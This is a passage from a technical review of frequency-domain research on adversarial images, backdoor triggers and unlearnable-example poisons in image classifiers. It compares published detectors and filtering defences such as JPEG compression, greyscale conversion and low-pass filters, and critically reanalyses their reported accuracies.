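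In a separate experiment, Maiya and colleagues measured how much models needed each frequency band for learning. They divided the frequencies into four bands, randomly removed coefficients from one band during training, and tested the models on complete images. Removing 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest band had almost no effect except on CIFAR-10. A network can evidently learn the ten CIFAR-10 classes largely from finer detail, while ImageNet networks depend much more on coarse structure. These results don't measure vulnerability directly, but they suggest why the vulnerable bands differ.

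In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a more complicated pattern using wavelet packets, which repeatedly split an image into coarser and finer parts. After one split, the perturbation appeared mainly in the fine part. After further splits, the largest relative changes were in the finer components of low-frequency bands, and the highest band ranked third. Their attack, which combined those components with the lowest band, succeeded 99% of the time on average.

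### Perturbations follow the model's sensitivity

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, offer a more general explanation. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and apply a Fourier transform scaled to preserve energy, which gives the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. A model's sensitivity at frequency $k$ is the share of the gradient's power in a ring of radius $k$:

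$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F[u,v]|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F[u,v]|^2},$$

where $F$ is the transformed gradient and $r(u,v)$ is the distance from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number.

With ordinary training, sensitivity was highest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, in the middle range on ImageNet, and at low frequencies on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. These curves are biased toward higher frequencies because outer rings contain more coefficients. Even a gradient with equal power at every frequency would give a curve that rises until the ring reaches the edge of the spectrum. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore compatible with the even spread that Yin and colleagues found. The low-frequency peak on SVHN is more striking because it appears despite this bias.

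Perturbations had much the same spectra as the sensitivities of the models they attacked, partly because PGD follows the gradient. If an attacker takes a single step with a limit on total squared size, the perturbation is the gradient rescaled, so the two spectra have exactly the same shape. Krishnamachari and colleagues ran a more informative test, using a training penalty to make networks sensitive mainly to middle frequencies. The perturbations shifted to those frequencies too.

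Changing the data has a similar effect. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight!*, reversed the order of frequencies in CIFAR-10, so that coarse content became fine and vice versa. During adversarial training on the original images, the perturbations had plenty of low-frequency energy. On the reversed images, they stayed at high frequencies throughout training. The classes and image size were the same, so neither can explain the difference. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise attributes the perturbations' spectrum to both the dataset and the model's frequency bias.

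Low-frequency perturbations therefore matter most for models that depend on low frequencies. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), Huang, Tao and colleagues removed three quarters of the Fourier coefficients from the inputs of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose only from 43.12% to 46.12%. The same filter raised accuracy from 39.78% to 63.83% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different objective, so the method of attack also matters. Krishnamachari and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker in which low-frequency attacks fooled adversarially trained ImageNet models but were less effective against ordinary ones.

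### Transformers and larger images

Most recent tests support the view that the vulnerable frequency band varies. Chen and colleagues got a different result when they repeated their filtering experiment on vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. Low frequencies alone produced a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between clean and adversarial images, and the attacks worked mainly through low and middle frequencies. The pattern held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

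Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, make the strongest recent case that adversarial perturbations are mostly at higher frequencies. They studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, on ImageNet. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a perturbation limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible wavy patterns. In four versions of CLIP with transformer image encoders, between 89% and 95% of the gradient's energy was at middle and high frequencies.

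Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The defence that Nie and colleagues propose uses a filter of radius 40, which covers 10% of the coefficients of a 224-pixel image and 4.5% of those of a 336-pixel image. If their low band has the same radius, a gradient with its energy spread evenly across frequencies would have 90% of that energy outside the band at the smaller size and 95.5% at the larger. They measured 89.0% to 90.2% for the three models with smaller inputs and 94.8% for the one with larger inputs, so the gradients may have nearly flat spectra.

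The eightfold difference between the limits is better evidence. If the limit were on total squared size, an attacker using only the low band, with a tenth of the gradient's energy, would need a perturbation about $\sqrt{0.9/0.1}=3$ times as large as an attacker using the other nine tenths. Nie and colleagues limited each pixel instead, so the comparison is rough, but the low band seems harder to exploit than its small share of the energy would explain.

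Part of the disagreement is about what counts as low frequency. A wave with 42 cycles in each direction across a 224-pixel image falls in the lower half of the frequencies that Maiya and colleagues tested, but well outside the band from 0 to 30 that Nie and colleagues give as an example of low frequencies. The same attack could therefore be called "low-frequency" in one paper and "mid-to-high-frequency" in the other.

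Low-frequency perturbations can also be effective. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted PGD attacks on vision-language models were all highly effective at a limit of 8/255. Attackers can also shape a perturbation's spectrum through the method they use to generate it. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses an image generator's decoder to produce perturbations with most of their energy near zero frequency. Nie and colleagues found that their own defence, which relies on a low-pass-filtered copy of the input, kept only 3.7% accuracy against an attack that adjusted colours across the whole image.

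### The consequence for training data

Poisoners make several kinds of unlearnable example using the gradients of a surrogate, a model that stands in for the unknown one to be trained later. According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), error-minimising noise uses a normally trained surrogate, a more robust variant uses an adversarially trained one, and targeted adversarial poisoning uses a fixed, pretrained model.

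Error-minimising noise lowers the loss and an attack raises it, but this difference only reverses the sign of a gradient step, which leaves the power spectrum unchanged. A poison of this kind should therefore be concentrated in the frequencies to which its surrogate is most sensitive, and noise from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 surrogate should be coarser than noise from an ordinary one. This is an inference from attacks on fully trained models, and the repeated updates used to make a poison could alter the spectrum. Also, not every adversarial perturbation makes a good poison. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* notes that the usual 20-step PGD examples do not mislead networks during training the way unlearnable examples do.

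Poisons made without gradients don't depend on a surrogate model in this way. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) describes synthetic poisons built from random low-frequency noise. The paper's reasoning is that convolutional networks learn such patterns easily.

A defender who filters the training images must choose a cut-off without knowing how the poison was made, and the accuracy lost at a given cut-off varies greatly between datasets. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested ordinary networks on images that kept only the lowest third or so of the frequency range along each axis. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 77.2% on a 25-class subset of ImageNet, and from 94.9% to 18.6% on CIFAR-10, which is not far above guessing. Training on filtered images would recover some of the lost accuracy. But a cut-off high enough to preserve the fine detail in CIFAR-10 would let through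 much of a poison in the low to middle frequencies where Maiya and colleagues found ImageNet models vulnerable.

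## How do detectors find poisoned images from their frequencies?

Some detectors need only the image. They calculate its spectrum and pass the coefficients to a small classifier, so a defender can run them before training a model on the data. Zeng and colleagues built a detector of this kind for backdoor triggers. Other detectors, such as the later method FREAK, also need a trained model because they measure how strongly the model's output depends on each frequency in the image.

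### A classifier trained on imitation triggers

A defender rarely has examples of the attacker's trigger, so Zeng and colleagues made substitutes by damaging clean images in ways likely to leave similar traces at high frequencies. They added white rectangles of random size and position, rectangles of random colour, Gaussian noise, randomly shaped shadows, and faint copies of other images from the same dataset. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the DCTs of clean images from those of damaged ones. The defender flags a new image if the classifier labels its DCT as damaged.

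For CIFAR-10, the training set contained 50,000 clean and 50,000 damaged images. The test set contained 10,000 clean images and 10,000 with a real trigger. None of the test triggers had appeared in training. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and PubFig (faces). For comparison, they also trained a classifier on raw pixels. The table shows the share of triggered images that each classifier flagged.

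| Trigger | CIFAR-10, DCT | CIFAR-10, pixels | GTSRB, DCT | PubFig, DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets white square | 90.50% | 1.38% | 92.55% | 96.94% |
| Trojan watermark | 99.99% | 72.19% | 100% | 100% |
| Trojan square | 99.82% | 12.59% | 99.94% | 100% |
| Natural image | 99.61% | 10.24% | 95.00% | 100% |
| Blend | 96.30% | 30.90% | 99.43% | 100% |
| Perturbation with limited total squared size | 99.99% | 56.46% | 100% | Not tested |
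| Perturbation of a limited number of pixels | 100% | 0.00% | 99.94% | Not tested |
| Smile made with a GAN | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

The average detection rate over the 20 combinations of trigger and dataset that used the DCT is 98.5%. The false-alarm rates vary more. On a test set that is half clean, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images passed, so the share passed is twice the accuracy minus the detection rate. The published accuracies imply false-alarm rates of about 2.3% on CIFAR-10, 12% on GTSRB and 1.4% on PubFig. For the smile trigger, however, the accuracy implies a rate of 12% on PubFig, although the clean faces should be the same as for the other triggers. That may be a misprint, since the smile trigger's accuracy and detection rate both also appear in the GTSRB results.

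The pixel classifier flagged 1.9% of clean images in the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, a slightly higher rate than for images with the white square. On PubFig it caught 72% of the BadNets images but also flagged 66% of the clean ones. Since the DCT is reversible, the pixels contain the same information as the coefficients, so the difference in results must come from how easily a classifier learns from each. The BadNets result is still surprising, because the training images included white rectangles. A pixel classifier designed for the task might do better.

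The real triggers did influence the choice of detector. Zeng and colleagues compared eight classifiers on these triggers using CIFAR-10, and chose a six-layer convolutional network because it alone detected at least 90% of images with each trigger tested. A linear classifier detected only 28% of BadNets images, and a five-layer network detected 77%. The five-layer and six-layer networks were almost equally accurate on the training data, at 98.58% and 98.64%, so a defender with only imitation triggers would have had little reason to prefer one to the other. On PubFig, whose images are 224 pixels wide, a linear classifier was enough.

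Independent tests gave more varied results. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the published code against seven attacks. It measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 0.989 for BadNets and 0.966 for Blend, close to the original results. It scored 0.566 for WaNet, an attack that warps the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern.

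On CIFAR-100, the detector's score for WaNet was about 0.43, so it tended to rate warped images as cleaner than untouched ones. This may be because warping interpolates between neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine detail. The imitation triggers mostly add fine detail, so a classifier trained on them may treat a loss of detail as a sign that an image is clean.

The BadNets score also fell, to 0.710 on TinyImageNet and 0.526 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, although Blend still scored 0.999 and 0.998. Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. A small square may add too little energy to a large, detailed photograph. But the original detector caught nearly 97% of BadNets-poisoned face images of a similar size, so the subject matter or patch size probably matters too.

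### Simpler measurements of the spectrum

A detector can also reduce the whole spectrum to one number. *LADDER* (2024), which proposes a backdoor attack, tests one such measure as a possible defence. It takes the DCT of each colour channel, groups the coefficients by their distance from zero frequency, averages each group, and measures the slope of the resulting curve. Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the slope was smaller for clean images than for any attack in the comparison. However, these averages alone do not give a detection rate, because that also depends on how much the slope varies among clean images.

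A detector trained on a real trigger instead of imitations can do poorly on other triggers. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the logarithms of Fourier magnitudes, using images that carried one particular pattern. The classifier found part of that pattern's signature in new images, but it was less effective on a coarser version of the pattern and close to chance on a different attack. The random damage that Zeng and colleagues used imitates a wider range of triggers, but not WaNet's.

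### Finding unusual responses in a trained model

Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, started from the idea that a backdoored model should rely on different frequencies when a trigger is present. Their detector, FREAK, takes the model's largest output $s$ for an image and calculates how $s$ would change if each wave already in the image became slightly stronger. With the factor $1/MN$ in the forward Fourier transform, the chain rule gives

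$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial |F[u,v]|}=\sum_{m,n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x[m,n]}\cos\!\left(2\pi\Big(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\Big)+\phi[u,v]\right),$$

where $x[m,n]$ is a pixel value and $\phi[u,v]$ is the phase of the wave. The cosine is the wave itself, with its crests where they are in the image. The gradient is large when strengthening that wave would change many pixels in directions that raise the output.

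The defender first calibrates the detector on 160 clean images:

1. For each image, calculate the gradients and mark the 5,000 frequencies with the largest values. Add up the marks within small blocks of the spectrum to make a coarse map.
2. Average the marks for 32 of the images to make a reference map.
3. Measure the distance from the reference map to the map of each of the other 128 images. FREAK uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how many marks would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other.
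4. Fit a Gaussian curve to the 128 distances and calculate the log-likelihood of each distance under that curve.
5. Record the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihoods.

The detector then makes a map for each new image, measures its distance from the reference map, and calculates the log-likelihood. It flags the image if the log-likelihood is more than one standard deviation from the mean recorded in step 5. The detector can therefore flag an image because the model responded to either unusually coarse or unusually fine waves.

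Hammoud and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet, with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images for each attack. The first three attacks in the table place their triggers at chosen frequencies, and the others alter the pixels directly.

| Attack | Trigger | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYO | Changes at the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive | 99.25% | 1.56% |
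| FTrojan | Fixed waves at middle and high frequencies | 100% | 1.39% |
| FIBA | Low frequencies of another picture | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| BadNets | Small square | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| SIG | Regular stripes from a sine wave | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blend | Faint copy of another picture | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 2.34% | 1.95% |

Hammoud and colleagues say the rate is lower for FIBA because clean models also rely on low frequencies, so the trigger changes the map less. FREAK did worse on WaNet and Blend. It flagged WaNet's warped images hardly more often than clean ones, and it missed nine tenths of the Blend images, which the image-only classifier usually caught on the dataset it was trained for. Using the model therefore helps against some triggers but does not replace inspecting the image.

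The defender can reduce false alarms by widening the accepted range. With a limit of four standard deviations, the false-alarm rate for FIBA fell to 1.25%, but the detection rate fell to 65%. The same limit worked better for CYO, with a false-alarm rate of 0.39% and a detection rate of 96.09%.

In theory, the standard limit produces more false alarms than Hammoud and colleagues measured. If the distances followed a single Gaussian curve, the log-likelihood would be a constant minus $z^2/2$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations between a distance and the average distance. For clean images, $z^2/2$ would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the rule would flag every image with $z^2/2$ above 1.21, including about 12% of clean images. The published rates were only 1.4% to 5.3%, so the distances were probably not Gaussian, perhaps because a few extreme clean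 images widened the accepted range. Yang and colleagues later tested FREAK against their checkerboard on CIFAR-10 and measured a false-alarm rate of 13.86%.

### Fourier detectors for adversarial images

Other researchers had already used Fourier coefficients to find adversarial images, which an attacker presents to a trained model. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with five methods and trained a separate linear classifier for each on the Fourier magnitudes of clean and attacked images. Using only the images, the classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.997 against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient, and 0.979 against PGD. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.03 of the brightness range, or about 8/255.

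The scores were only 0.609 against DeepFool and 0.561 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. These two attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, so they leave less to detect. A classifier that used phases instead of magnitudes performed close to chance on all five attacks.

Harder and colleagues also divided the spectrum into four bands and concluded that the attacks mainly affected middle frequencies. For an iterative attack similar to PGD, the lowest and highest bands, each used alone, gave AUROCs of 0.538 and 0.590, while the two middle bands gave 0.980 and 0.985. But they numbered the bands from 0 to 32, and an image 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles. In the usual layout of a Fourier array, positions 17 to 31 hold the mirror images of frequencies 15 down to 1. If the bands followed that layout, the "highest" band contained the same coarse waves as the lowest, and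 the "middle" bands contained the finest ones. That would explain why the scores come in two similar pairs, and it would fit other evidence that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are most vulnerable at high frequencies.

Harder and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the outputs of the network's intermediate layers to detect DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images. They raised the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 to 0.922 and 0.933 by using the phases of those outputs. This version needs the trained network, and they left open how it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

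A follow-up by Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, tested detection of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the image-only detector caught every attacked CIFAR-10 image and 99.3% of attacked ImageNet images. The abstract reports these rates as "detection accuracy", but they don't account for false alarms. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 87.1% on ImageNet. If half the test images were clean, those scores imply false-alarm rates of about 4% and 29%.

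Weaker attacks were much harder to find. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, AutoAttack still fooled the ImageNet model 99.9% of the time. The image-only detector flagged 56% of the attacked images, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged about 55% of the clean ones.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, confirmed that the smallest perturbations were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, their image-only detector caught all the AutoAttack images but missed 53% of the DeepFool images and 43% of the Carlini–Wagner images. A version based on the magnitudes of intermediate outputs missed 47% and 41% respectively, with F1 scores close to random guessing. Larger images made AutoAttack easier to detect but helped little with the other two attacks. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*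 (2021) added maps of local frequency content and reported better results on CIFAR-10, but also reported failures on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

Researchers still use the image-only detectors for comparison. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) applies them to attacks on models that enlarge images, and notes that these models change high frequencies even without an attack. None of these experiments tested the detectors on poisoned training data. Unlearnable examples often have a similar limit on how much each pixel can change, so the same features might reveal them, but a detector that works when the limit is 8/255 may fail on a fainter poison.

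### Which detectors work before training?

The classifier of Zeng and colleagues, the slope test and the image-only Fourier classifiers can all screen a training set before anyone trains a model on it. They don't use the labels, so they can check for both clean-label and dirty-label poisons.

FREAK and the detectors based on intermediate layers need a trained model. A defender could train a model on the suspect data, run FREAK on every training image, remove the flagged ones and train again. That would require at least one extra training run and 160 images known to be clean. The defender would also have to assume that the first model had learned the backdoor, because otherwise triggered images would not be expected to produce unusual gradients. Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK only on images given to an already trained model.

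### How many flags are correct?

At a poisoning rate of 1%, as an earlier example showed, about seven in ten flags from the CIFAR-10 detector would be wrong. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the images is poisoned, and a detector has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $a$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}.$$

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the detection rate $d$ is 90.5% and the false-alarm rate $a$ is about 2.3%. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training images are poisoned. The detector flags about 4,525 of them and 1,035 of the clean images, so about four flags in five are correct. That share falls as poisoned images become rarer, and below a poisoning rate of about 2.5% most flags are wrong. On GTSRB, where the false-alarm rate is 12%, slightly more than half the flags would be wrong even at a poisoning rate of 10%.

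Suppose that only 20 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, which is how many Yang and colleagues needed for their checkerboard attack. At the BadNets detection rate, the detector would catch about 18 of them and flag about 1,150 clean images, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be poisoned. For half to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 2,800. Even the 0.39% false-alarm rate that FREAK reached against CYO with its widest range would give about 195 false alarms.

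The total number of flags would not reveal the attack either. A clean dataset of this size would also produce about 1,150 flags, with a standard deviation of about 34 if the errors were independent, and the poison adds only 18. Counting the flags in each class helps when all the poison is in one class, as in a clean-label attack. Each of the ten classes would have about 115 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the target class would have 18 more flags. But chance alone would produce an excess that large in at least one class about two times in five.

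If the defender discards every flagged image, the images the detector misses matter more than the false alarms. The detector would miss about two of 20 poisoned images and about 475 of 5,000, even though a much larger share of its flags would be correct with 5,000. False alarms are a bigger problem when a person has to examine each flagged image, or when the detector screens inputs to a working service and rejects legitimate ones.

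## Can filtering or compressing the training set remove the poison?

A filter treats every training image alike, so the defender does not have to identify the poisoned ones, but clean images lose detail too. Strong JPEG compression defeats many unlearnable examples on CIFAR-10, but a plain low-pass filter defeats far fewer, which suggests that JPEG does more than remove high frequencies.

### Low-pass filters and blurring

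Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, propose an unlearnable example designed to survive filtering, and they tested older kinds with a Fourier low-pass filter. They scale frequencies so that the fastest wave straight down or straight across the image has the value 1. In an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, a wave with $u$ cycles down and $v$ cycles across then has the value

$$r=2\sqrt{\frac{u^2}{H^2}+\frac{v^2}{W^2}}.$$

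The filter keeps the coefficients with $r$ at or below a chosen cut-off, sets the others to zero and transforms back. Their usual cut-off of 0.5 keeps waves of up to 8 cycles in a CIFAR-10 image, or about a fifth of the coefficients.

Gaussian blur is a more gradual filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, it multiplies the amplitude of a wave of $f$ cycles across $N$ pixels by about $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2/N^2}$. In an image 32 pixels wide, a blur with a $\sigma$ of 1 pixel keeps 73% of the amplitude at 4 cycles, 29% at 8 cycles, and less than 1% at 16 cycles.

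The strength of the blur matters a great deal. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, found Gaussian blur nearly useless against unlearnable examples, but they used a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels. At that setting, each neighbouring pixel has $e^{-50}$ times the weight of the central one, so the filter leaves the image unchanged. Their plain three-by-three average blurred images much more strongly. A model trained on clean images averaged this way was only 45.32% accurate on ordinary test images, probably because it had never seen fine detail.

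### How JPEG changes an image

JPEG compression was designed to make files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed and Resized JPEG Images* and Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, describe the same main steps:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Store the colour channels at a lower resolution.
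3. Divide each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and take the DCT of each block.
4. Divide each coefficient by a step size from a table, and round the result to the nearest whole number.

The last step is called quantisation. A program opening the file multiplies each whole number by its step size, so a coefficient $S$ with step size $Q$ becomes $Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(S/Q)$. Any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero.

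*Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (2021) prints JPEG's standard tables of step sizes. At quality 50, the step size is 18 for a brightness wave with two cycles from the top of the block to the bottom. JPEG divides a coefficient of 130 by 18, stores the result (about 7.2) as 7, and restores it as 7 × 18 = 126. A coefficient of 7 becomes 7/18 ≈ 0.4, which rounds to zero. For a colour wave of the same frequency, the step size is 99, so even a coefficient of 49 rounds to zero. At quality 10, all these steps are five times as large, up to the limit of 255 in ordinary JPEG files.

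However, JPEG rounds the sum of picture and poison, not the poison alone. Suppose the rounding step is 18 and the poison raises a coefficient from 130 to 137. JPEG rounds 130 to 126 and 137 to 144, so a change of 7 becomes a change of 18. In other pictures, both values round to the same number and the change disappears. If the picture's coefficients vary by much more than one step, these effects cancel, and the average change is still 7. JPEG therefore removes a faint pattern most cleanly where the picture's own coefficients are close to zero, as they often are at high frequencies. Elsewhere, it mostly adds rounding errors that make the pattern harder to detect.

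Mild compression can even strengthen a fine pattern. One example is a checkerboard of single pixels that raises and lowers brightness by 10 levels out of 255, like the trigger of Yang and colleagues. In a flat part of the picture, its largest coefficient is about 66, at the highest frequency in the block. At quality 50, the step size for that frequency is 99, so the coefficient rounds up to 99. It rounds to zero only below a quality of about 38.

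Das and colleagues proposed JPEG compression as a defence against adversarial images at test time, reasoning that the perturbations lie at high frequencies. It works poorly against an attacker who knows about it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked an ImageNet classifier through its JPEG step, reducing its accuracy to 0.24% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A defender who filters training data is in a better position, because the poisoner has to release the images before the defender chooses how to treat them.

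### Image Shortcut Squeezing

Liu and colleagues tested JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale on 12 kinds of unlearnable example. They poisoned all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, treated them, trained a ResNet-18 and measured its accuracy on clean test images. Without treatment, accuracy averaged about 32%. The treatment, which they call Image Shortcut Squeezing, raised the average to 81.73%, 37.97 percentage points higher than the best earlier preprocessing method.

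That average is close to the 82.0% in their detailed results for applying JPEG at quality 10 to everything. Picking the better of greyscale and JPEG for each poison gives 85.8%, but a defender would have to know which kind of poison the images contain.

The right treatment depends mainly on the surrogate model used to compute the poison. Surrogates early in training produced broad patches with large differences between the colour channels. This includes error-minimising noise, because its surrogate is still learning while the poisoner computes the noise. Fully trained surrogates produced fine patterns, as in targeted adversarial poisoning and self-ensemble protection, which combines several saved versions of a surrogate.

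Greyscale conversion replaces the three channels with a weighted sum, usually 0.299 of red, 0.587 of green and 0.114 of blue. A patch that adds 8 to red and subtracts 4 from green changes this sum by less than 0.1, so it nearly disappears, whatever its size. Greyscale raised accuracy from 21.05% to 93.01% on data poisoned with error-minimising noise. It failed against self-ensemble protection, where accuracy was 3.57%.

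Liu and colleagues also tried copying one colour channel into the other two. This keeps all of that channel's noise, yet accuracy with error-minimising noise still rose to between 86.60% and 87.91%. The model had evidently been relying largely on differences between the channels.

Their explanation for the two kinds of pattern is less secure. They cite the finding that networks fit low frequencies before high ones, but that finding concerns the frequency of the function a network learns, not the spatial frequency of an image, so it does not imply that a network early in training prefers broad patches of colour. Their direct comparison is better evidence. They computed poisons from the same kind of surrogate after 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 passes through the data, and the patterns became visibly finer as training went on, whether the poison minimised or maximised the error.

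The next table shows their results for different JPEG qualities.

| JPEG quality | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Targeted adversarial poisoning | Self-ensemble protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 94.68% | 21.05% | 8.17% | 3.85% |
| 90 | 93.06% | 21.98% | 11.97% | 8.06% |
| 70 | 91.85% | 42.23% | 57.45% | 59.09% |
| 50 | 90.80% | 54.22% | 77.98% | 82.25% |
| 30 | 89.49% | 70.48% | 84.82% | 87.57% |
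| 10 | 85.38% | 81.50% | 83.87% | 84.37% |

For the two fine-grained poisons, quality 30 worked best, and stronger compression only damaged the pictures. Error-minimising noise needed quality 10.

The treatments did less well on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where a model trained on clean images reached 62.04% accuracy. Against targeted adversarial poisoning, JPEG raised accuracy from 24.64% to 44.74%. Against a robust variant of error-minimising noise, JPEG raised it only from 11.12% to 18.16%, while greyscale raised it to 44.70%. Against LSP, the simple separable patterns of Yu and colleagues, each treatment raised accuracy only from 26.32% to about 31%. One possible reason is that an 8-pixel JPEG block covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but a much smaller part of a large photograph. There, a broad patch mostly changes the average of each block, which JPEG stores fairly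 precisely.

### Why a low-pass filter is not enough

Cai and colleagues applied their low-pass filter to five older kinds of unlearnable example, again with all the training images poisoned. In a separate test they combined the filter with JPEG compression. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. EMN is error-minimising noise, and the later methods TUE, GUE and PUE are transferable, game and provably unlearnable examples.

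| Training images | No treatment | Low-pass filter | Low-pass filter and JPEG at quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 90.41% | 82.24% |
| EMN | 16.42% | 23.56% | 81.93% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.16% | 82.03% |
| TUE | 10.03% | 52.16% | 59.53% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 41.97% | 78.88% |
| PUE | 10.62% | 23.60% | 54.84% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the older poisons work mainly through high frequencies. The results for LSP and TUE partly support this, although filtering still left both models more than 35 points below the one trained on filtered clean images. For EMN, the filter removed about four fifths of the Fourier coefficients but gained only 7 points. Most of what makes this noise effective must therefore survive at low frequencies.

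Adding JPEG then brought EMN almost level with clean images. The low-pass filter seems to have contributed very little, since Liu and colleagues reached 81.50% with JPEG alone. JPEG must be doing something that the filter does not, most likely its coarse rounding of colour. For example, a smooth colour wave with half a cycle across a block and a height of 7 levels, just inside the usual limit of 8 for these poisons, has a coefficient of about 40. At quality 10 the step size is 90, so in a grey block the coefficient rounds to zero and the wave disappears. The low-pass filter would leave the wave untouched, because it has the lowest frequency above zero that the block can hold. The success of greyscale, which removes no frequencies from the picture's brightness, also supports this explanation.

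Filtering out the low frequencies instead did not disarm the poisons either. With a high-pass filter at the same cut-off, accuracy was 10.46% for EMN and 9.81% for LSP, so the high-frequency part of the noise was also enough to do the damage. Surprisingly, a model trained on clean images with only the finest detail left, at a cut-off of 0.9, was still 90.41% accurate on unfiltered images.

Even with both treatments, TUE and PUE kept accuracy more than 20 points below that of the clean model. Neither coarse colour nor fine detail seems to explain their effect fully, and Cai and colleagues did not test greyscale.

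The filter's effect also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, training on low-pass-filtered PUE images gave 56.23% accuracy, against 63.20% for filtered clean images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy stayed at or below 22.79% for all five older poisons, although filtering barely reduced accuracy for clean images. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 raised accuracy above 60% for most of these poisons. This agrees with Krishnamachari and colleagues' finding that networks trained on SVHN are most sensitive at low frequencies.

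### The cost in clean accuracy

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the low-pass filter lowered accuracy from 94.66% to 90.41%. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, accuracy fell by about 2 points with greyscale and about 9 with JPEG at quality 10. The losses are greater when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.27% to 63.20% with the low-pass filter and from 77.44% to 57.79% with JPEG.

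This loss of accuracy occurs whether or not there is any poison, and it often exceeds the benefit when only part of the training set is poisoned. Liu and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images at random. With error-minimising noise on 80% of the images, the untreated model was still 86.63% accurate because it could learn from the remaining clean ones. JPEG reduced this to 84.93%, while greyscale raised it to 90.96%. At the same 80% poisoning rate, JPEG at quality 10 lowered accuracy for all 11 poisons tested.

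JPEG compression can help greatly when the poison covers a whole class. Liu and colleagues added error-minimising noise to every car image in the training set and left the other nine classes clean. A model trained on these images recognised 0.10% of clean test cars, and compressing the training images with JPEG raised this to 94.30%. A person who protects every photograph of their own face creates a similar situation in a face-recognition dataset, where each person is a class. The model could then fail to recognise that person with little change in its overall accuracy.

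Filtering may also be unnecessary if the builder starts from a pretrained model. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a CLIP model on CIFAR-10. Error-minimising noise lowered its accuracy only from 90.52% to 90.19%, while applying the low-pass filter to the clean data lowered it to 88.73%.

### Removing one frequency band at a time

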